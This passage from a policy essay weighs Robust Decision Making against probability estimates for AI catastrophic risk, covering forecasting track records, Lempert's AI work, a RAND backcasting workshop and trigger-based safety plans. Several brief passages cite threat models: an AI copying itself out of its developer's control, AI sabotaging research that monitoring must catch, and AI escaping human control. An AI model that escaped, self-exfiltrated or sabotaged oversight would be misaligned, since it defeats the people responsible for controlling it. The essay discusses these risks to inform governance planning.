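Any choice about AI, like a choice about flood walls, implies probabilities for the possible futures. A government that chooses A when its payoff in future 3 is −1,000 is acting as if that future were less than 1.9 percent likely. Others can challenge that estimate only if the government discloses it.

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* defends subjective probability as the conventional and generally excellent tool for handling uncertainty. Counting the arguments on each side doesn't work, because many of them share assumptions. People who build an explicit model at least have to show how they combined the views of different experts.

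Lempert's side can reasonably reply that A and B require only a judgement about whether the risk is above or below 1.9 percent. This helps most when a precaution is cheap. If a safeguard costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 1,000, it is worth buying at any probability above 0.1 percent, and people with very different views of AI may all put the risk above that. The reply helps much less with an expensive pause, because the 0 to 10 percent range for extinction spans the 1.9 percent threshold, so people still have to argue about the probability.

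Defenders of probability can also object that RDM's choice of futures implicitly weights the results, even when no one assigns probabilities. Suppose a regret of 10 or less counts as acceptable. A is then acceptable in future 1 but not in future 3, and the reverse is true of B. If an analyst runs nine variants of future 1 and one of future 3, A is acceptable in 90 percent of the futures. If the proportions are reversed, B is acceptable in 90 percent of them.

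Judging strategies by their worst regret avoids the counting, but it can let a single extreme future settle the choice. If A can lose 1,000 in future 3, its worst regret is more than 1,000 however far-fetched that future is. Someone has to decide which futures are too far-fetched to include, which is also a judgement about probability. Sarma and colleagues describe a similar trap in policy, where pointing to a possible catastrophe can justify almost any spending on safety, while the downsides of too much caution, such as research that nobody pursues, are easy to overlook.

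Lempert's own practice answers part of this objection. Anyone who disliked the implicit weights in the 2003 calculation for Safety Valve could replace them. But this works only for futures already in the model. A future nobody thought of gets a weight of zero, as it does in a conventional forecast.

### Forecasts that someone can score

One advantage of a probability is that people can score it afterwards, at least when the question has an answer within a few years. A common measure is the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Forecasters who answer hundreds of questions can find out whether they are too confident.

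RAND has put serious effort into this kind of work. According to *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (2024), it took over an existing platform and launched its Forecasting Initiative in September 2024. RAND (2025) wanted the initiative to become the world's leading crowdsourced forecasting enterprise on policy questions. The initiative has since closed, leaving an archive of 200,901 forecasts by 3,433 people, with 298 scored questions.

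There is good evidence that scoring goes along with improvement. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly pits a team of AI systems against professional human forecasters. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the AI team trailed by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by only 0.26 points in the summer of 2026, a gap that was not statistically significant.

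Policy questions are harder to forecast because they are usually about what would happen if a government did something. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead people about a policy's effects. For example, governments might adopt strict AI rules because of a serious accident, so strict rules could be associated with further accidents without causing them. The institute is studying the problem with a computer strategy game. Unlike with AI policy, researchers can reload a saved position in the game, change one thing and see what follows.

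Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman, from RAND and Metaculus, try to combine the two approaches in *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*. A team defines the issue, writes scenarios, and breaks them down into signals that would show which one is developing. It turns the most informative signals into questions with clear answers and maps how they relate to the scenarios. Forecasters put probabilities on the answers, and the team revises the scenarios when the forecasts change or something unexpected happens. Then it briefs policymakers and repeats the process. A scenario in which people lose control of AI is too vague to score, but forecasts of whether AI will be doing more than half of AI research by a given date could be scored. Sarma and colleagues propose that threshold as a trigger for reassessing plans.

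Others at RAND also see the approaches as complementary. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) recommends forecasting as an addition to methods such as scenario planning. Sarma and colleagues want planners to use AGI forecasts to structure scenarios, but not to optimise a plan around one date. They think better forecasting still helps an adaptive plan, because planners know what to watch and are less likely to be surprised. This combination seems sensible, but it doesn't supply a reliable p(doom), since a forecaster can be good at predicting the signals and still misjudge what they lead to.

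### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd compared recent predictions about AI with what had happened. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), he found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. What they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid progress published in 2025, was among the most accurate predictions, with events moving at 70 to 90 percent of its pace.

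Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an open problem of Millennium Prize difficulty in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. He had put the chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027 at 7 percent. Alexander adds that in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters still put the chance of it happening that year at 5 percent.

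This strongly supports Lempert's complaint about best estimates. Averaging many forecasts cancels errors that point in different directions, but here most pointed the same way. A plan based on the middle of expert opinion would have been late, and a good record on geopolitical questions did not keep forecasters from making the same error.

The scoring also lends some support to the case for using probabilities. Todd could find the errors only because people had committed themselves to numbers, and some groups did clearly better than others. He also traced some of his own mistakes to early 2025, when he couldn't tell whether a recent acceleration would last and often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had corrected this by the end of the year, and his later forecasts were more accurate. But he was scoring himself along with everyone else, over only 18 months, and the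 group that did best this time may not do best next time.

RDM would not automatically have done better. If planners in early 2025 had based their range of futures only on superforecasters and academic surveys, they might well have missed what happened. If they had also included the forecasts of company leaders and AI 2027, the range would have covered it, and they would not have had to decide who was right.

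None of the forecasts Todd scored was a probability of catastrophe. Predicting how fast AI will improve at mathematics is a different skill from judging whether people will keep control of AI. The company leaders who forecast the pace of progress well also have commercial reasons to play down the danger.

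## What Lempert has written about AI, and how far his method fits it

Lempert has written about AI mainly to ask what a good future with it would look like. Apart from the catastrophic risk assessment of 2024, he published an essay and two joint pieces in 2019, a joint paper in 2023 and the proceedings of a workshop in 2025. None of them appears to contain an RDM analysis. RAND's *Expert Insights* series lists the method's areas as water planning, energy and coastal resilience.

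### Bezos World and the Levellers

Lempert (2019) wrote in *Bezos World or Levelers* that AI would change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, yet much of the policy debate was limited to projecting current trends and managing the problems. He wanted to explore how AI could make fundamentally different worlds possible, including one that would need algorithms with goals different from the usual ones. The title contrasts the founder of Amazon with the Levellers, radicals of the English Civil War who demanded a wider vote and equality before the law.

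He developed the idea later that year in a working group at the UCLA School of Law. In *Could AI Drive Transformative Social Progress?* (2019), Parson, Lempert and colleagues asked what it would take for AI to make people freer and more equal. They started from the historical precedent of markets, whose early supporters expected them to bring equality as well as liberty by weakening the aristocracy. Then industrial economies of scale concentrated capital in a few hands, and it took antitrust law and trade unions to restore some balance.

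The group's first technical condition comes directly from RDM. Almost every automated decision system maximises a single score. A music service, for example, might always pick the song with the longest predicted listening time. Parson and colleagues suggest that AI systems should instead look for choices that do acceptably well under many assumptions about the world and about what people value. A music service based on RDM would also consider whether listeners were later glad they had heard a song, and would avoid songs that did badly on either measure. The group said that nobody had yet used RDM in machine learning, and called the idea hopeful speculation.

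Their second condition is that an AI system should serve its users rather than the company that made it. Ride-hailing drivers, for instance, could have AI agents that bargain with the platforms for them. Such systems are hard to design. A personal assistant would have to distinguish its user's long-term interests from passing impulses, and work out whether someone asking for a secluded spot is planning a picnic or a murder. The group also wanted people to monitor and adjust these systems over time, and did not want AI to permanently take over any kind of decision from humans.

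The political conditions may be even harder to meet. Systems like these would threaten powerful companies and wouldn't make their developers rich, so they would struggle to raise money. Parson and colleagues point out that OpenAI had turned to a for-profit structure because it couldn't raise enough as a nonprofit. They suggest starting with philanthropy, crowdfunding and open-source development, then moving to subscriptions, disclosed transaction fees or cooperatives. They admit that the programme is incomplete and came out of two days of discussion.

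The paper says little about catastrophe. It notes that successful work on aligning superhuman AI with human values would take the worst dangers out of politics altogether, but it calls that success a huge assumption. It also repeats the common worry that hypothetical super-AI distracts people from nearer problems.

Also in 2019, Lempert wrote about a world-building workshop with the architect Ann Pendleton-Jullian. In world-building, participants invent a future society in detail and work out how people would live in it. His 2023 paper with Benjamin Boudreaux, a RAND colleague, continued this work. All of it is based on the idea that policymakers who have pictured a desirable world with AI are more likely to choose policies that lead to one.

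### The 2024 workshop

On June 12, 2024, RAND and the Long Run Institute, a group that applies history to present-day decisions, brought 12 people together in Washington for a day. They included business leaders, financiers, technologists, government staff and two former members of Congress, one from each party. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes the day as a pilot. The organisers explicitly set aside doomsday scenarios and existential risk.

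The participants used backcasting: they started from a desired future and worked backwards to the steps that could lead to it. John Robinson pioneered the technique in energy planning in the early 1980s. Lempert and colleagues think forecasting can make people passive, because it focuses them on what will probably happen instead of what they want to happen. A fixed end point also leaves fewer paths to consider.

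Each of two groups received one scenario for 2045:

- In Rising Choir, power is decentralised. People use an open-source AI tool called V.O.I.C.E. to take part in decisions on everything from drinking fountains to treaties. There are two humanoid robots per person, and the world economy is twenty times larger. Regulation and technical limits have kept AI short of AGI.
- In The Singularis, people with AI implants live peacefully alongside people without them. AI systems allocate resources, and everyone works ten hours a week.

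Rising Choir came from a competition run by Existential Hope, a project that collects positive visions of the future. Lempert had taught the entrants world-building. RAND staff wrote The Singularis as a less decentralised counterpart to Rising Choir.

The groups had to imagine that they had written a bestseller in 2045 explaining how AI had, to everyone's surprise, helped humanity flourish. They had to work out what people had done between 2025 and 2030, and what had gone unexpectedly well or badly. After an hour, a journalist who covers AI interviewed a spokesperson from each group as if they were the author.

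In the morning, the Rising Choir group mostly criticized its scenario. Members doubted that V.O.I.C.E. would give expert knowledge enough weight, and pointed out that new technology hasn't always raised productivity. The Singularis group did find a path to its scenario. Patients with chronic diseases would ask for AI implants, regulators would approve them as treatments, and the treatments would gradually turn into enhancements. That raised the question of who would decide who got them.

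Over lunch, historians presented three cases from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. The first was about machines that displaced workers and the political movements that followed. The second was about electricity and other technologies that took a long time to raise growth and caused stock-market bubbles in the meantime. The third was about the monopolies of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The groups then went back to their pathways.

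The afternoon discussions were broader. The Rising Choir group talked about replacing institutions designed for the twentieth century, and about communities that had managed complicated shared problems without a central authority. It also concluded that AI would certainly not bring a technological singularity, a surprisingly confident prediction for such an exercise. The Singularis group discussed how regulators could keep up. Some of its members suspected that big AI companies had protected themselves from competitors by using scientists' warnings of existential risk to propose licensing rules.

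At the end of the day, participants raised these policy ideas:

- rethinking antitrust law for markets in which monopolies form quickly
- treating AI services that people depend on as utilities, with rules on price, reliability and equal access
- giving government more technical expertise, and a more flexible way of regulating
- cooperating across many countries so that rules and markets do not fragment

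Lempert and colleagues think the history helped, because the discussion widened after lunch. This is weak evidence, since the participants had also had all morning to raise their objections and might have broadened the discussion anyway. The organisers admit they made no formal evaluation, and suggest that future workshops give the historical cases to some groups and not others. They would also like participants to write their own scenarios, using more data, and would like to include a wider range of people. Most of the 12 participants already had links to RAND or the institute.

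### How close the workshop came to RDM

Lempert and colleagues hope that backcasting from several utopias will reveal near-term policies compatible with all of them. This resembles RDM's search for a robust strategy, because people who want different futures may still agree on the next step. Better technical expertise in government seems to fit both Rising Choir and The Singularis, because officials would need it to oversee V.O.I.C.E. and to decide which implants are safe. Breaking up large AI providers fits Rising Choir better than The Singularis, where AI systems coordinate much of the economy. The organisers didn't score the ideas against the two pathways, though, so these comparisons are only illustrative.

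The workshop was not an RDM analysis. Lempert describes RDM as combining scenarios with decision analysis, exploratory modelling and a method for testing a plan's assumptions. The workshop had scenarios but no computer model or measure of regret, and nobody searched for conditions under which a policy would fail. It also considered only two futures, both good. A policy could be a useful step towards both and still be disastrous in a future where AI escapes human control.

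### Proposals to model AI governance

Other people have suggested applying the full method to AI. One proposal on an internet forum recommends an agent-based model, in which simulated companies, regulators and members of the public respond to one another. A search algorithm would look for promising combinations of policies, and analysts would then test these in tens of thousands of futures. Some of its suggested inputs and outputs are:

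| Part of the analysis | Examples from the proposal |
|---|---|
| Uncertainties | Speed of capability gains, number of secret AGI projects, computing power needed for AGI, public willingness to resist |
| Policy levers | Tracking the chip supply, audits, licences for AGI development, safety research, better security at AI companies |
| Measures of success | Frequency and severity of harm, fairness, public trust, pace of AI progress, cost of compliance |

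Some of these would be hard to model. Unlike chip supply, which can be counted, "public trust" needs a definition before a computer can track it. The pace of AI progress is also an awkward measure of success, since people disagree about whether faster is better.

Another forum proposal is for shared software or a consultancy to help think tanks prepare for shocks such as a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. Its author mainly worries that think tanks might not have time to use it. Neither proposal included a working model, so neither has produced results.

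*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) uses ideas from RDM without running simulations. Leading AI companies publish safety policies describing what they will do when a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. These policies already contain triggers, but each company's triggers are internal and cover separate hazards. Mengesha gives the example of a model that copies itself out of a company's control but fails to improve itself further. No company's policy makes clear what should happen next or whom to call.

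Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file "if-then" plans for a shared set of scenarios. Each plan would state the trigger, the action and the resources set aside for it. Officials could then look for gaps and conflicts, and the organisations could practise together. He says a useful first version would need only some scenarios, willing participants, a reviewing body and regular exercises. He also warns that organisations might file impressive plans they don't intend to carry out.

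### A signpost for AI research

In an invented example of an adaptive plan for AI, the signpost is the share of a company's AI research that AI systems carry out without human direction, as estimated every month by outside assessors. The prepared response is that the company stops training more capable models until the assessors have confirmed that its monitoring catches deliberate sabotage by its own AI. This response must be in force before the share reaches 50 percent.

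The trigger has to be lower than 50 percent, because measuring the share and putting the response into effect both take time. If the share grows at a steady rate:

Trigger = 50 percent × 2^(−T/d)

T is the number of months needed to measure and respond, and d is the number of months the share takes to double.

| Doubling time | Trigger if T is 8 months | Trigger if T is 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 25 percent | 42 percent |
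| 4 months | 12.5 percent | 35 percent |
| 2 months | 3 percent | 25 percent |

If the response is slow and growth is fast, the company would have to act at 3 percent, where a small measurement error could set off the trigger. Mengesha points out that false alarms damage a system's credibility and create pressure to relax it, while missed alarms let harm build up. Preparing the response in advance helps with both problems, because it shortens T and so allows a higher trigger. But the formula is based on a known and constant doubling time, and in AI it may be neither.

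### Building a model nobody trusts yet

The Colorado River study could use a planning model that the river's managers already relied on. Robalino and Lempert could discard any simulated future that failed to reproduce fifty years of economic history. Nobody can check a model of AI catastrophe in that way, and running a bad model a thousand times may just repeat the same mistake.

When models are disputed, Lempert generally recommends using several. If an audit system fails under the same condition in models built on quite different theories, that condition deserves attention even if nobody fully believes any of the models. However, several models can all omit the same thing, particularly if their builders have read the same books. The think-tank proposal acknowledges that organisations using the same base model would be more likely to fail together.

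The method therefore seems better suited for now to narrower questions, such as how many auditors a regulator needs or how a chip shortage would affect a safety policy. People can also play some of the roles that equations can't represent. Girven describes crisis simulations at RAND that help officials test their assumptions about advanced AI and see where experts' intuitions differ. The simulations can suggest ways a plan might fail, but they are too few and too slow to replace thousands of computer runs.

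### When signposts come too late

After nearly thirty years, Bloom's simulated planner on the Colorado River still couldn't identify what kind of decline was happening. AI policymakers may have far less time. In the AI 2027 scenario, AI becomes able to replace the best human AI researchers during 2027. If that is right, a government that waits for a clear signal before drafting a law will almost certainly be too late.

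Parson and colleagues discuss an older version of this problem, the Collingridge paradox. Early in a technology's development, people don't know enough about its effects to control it well. By the time they do, powerful interests have grown up around it and resist control. Parson and colleagues regard this as a persistent tension, not as proof that control is impossible.

The best reply is that governments can prepare their response before the signpost changes. They can hire assessors, agree on tests and pass laws granting the necessary powers now, all of which would also be useful if progress turned out slower. An RDM analyst would test 2027 as an arrival date alongside much later ones. If a plan worked only in the later futures, that would be a strong argument for taking some precautions immediately. This reply fails if the dangerous change happens inside a company before outsiders can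 measure it.

### Harms that cannot be undone

Adaptive plans rely on people noticing a mistake and correcting it. A water agency that builds too little can add a recycling plant later, at some cost. If an AI system permanently disempowered humanity, nobody could revise the plan.

Analysts who use the "domain criterion" count the futures in which a strategy fails, so a small overspend and human extinction each count as one failure. Measuring regret distinguishes the two, but only if someone puts a number on extinction. Analysts could instead reject any strategy that leads to an irreversible loss in a plausible future, though that brings back the dispute over which futures to include.

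Safety Valve would be a poor template here, because it relaxed pollution control when the cost got too high. For a permanent harm, it makes more sense to let precautions tighten quickly and require much stronger evidence to relax them. The 2019 condition that AI should never permanently remove a decision from human hands supports this approach. But caution can also cause irreversible harm. If a pause delays a medical treatment, some people who would have lived will die.

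### Keeping the commitment

Robalino and Lempert left open whether future legislatures would stick to the rules of their carbon plan. With AI, a company usually has to restrain itself while its competitors carry on. In February 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Mengesha's paper, published a month later, still described the leading companies' commitments to halt as firm.

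Adaptive plans are supposed to change, so a change of policy isn't always a broken promise. It depends on whether the plan specified beforehand what would justify the change. Mengesha notes that Anthropic had allowed for weakening its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without them. Such a rule is at least open and conditional, but it can let one careless company lower the standard for the rest.

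Mengesha suggests that companies post bonds, which they would lose if they ignored their own triggers. The bonds would have to be large, because a company that expects to earn billions by continuing might accept losing a small one. A law that applied the same trigger to every major developer would remove much of the competitive pressure within one country, though not between countries. Mengesha thinks a global agreement is unrealistic for now and would start with national registries, agreements between pairs of countries, or groups of companies. Experiments on climate cooperation suggest that even these smaller agreements may be difficult. When players didn't know where the dangerous threshold lay, they contributed too little to avoid crossing it, although they understood the stakes and would have preferred to cooperate.
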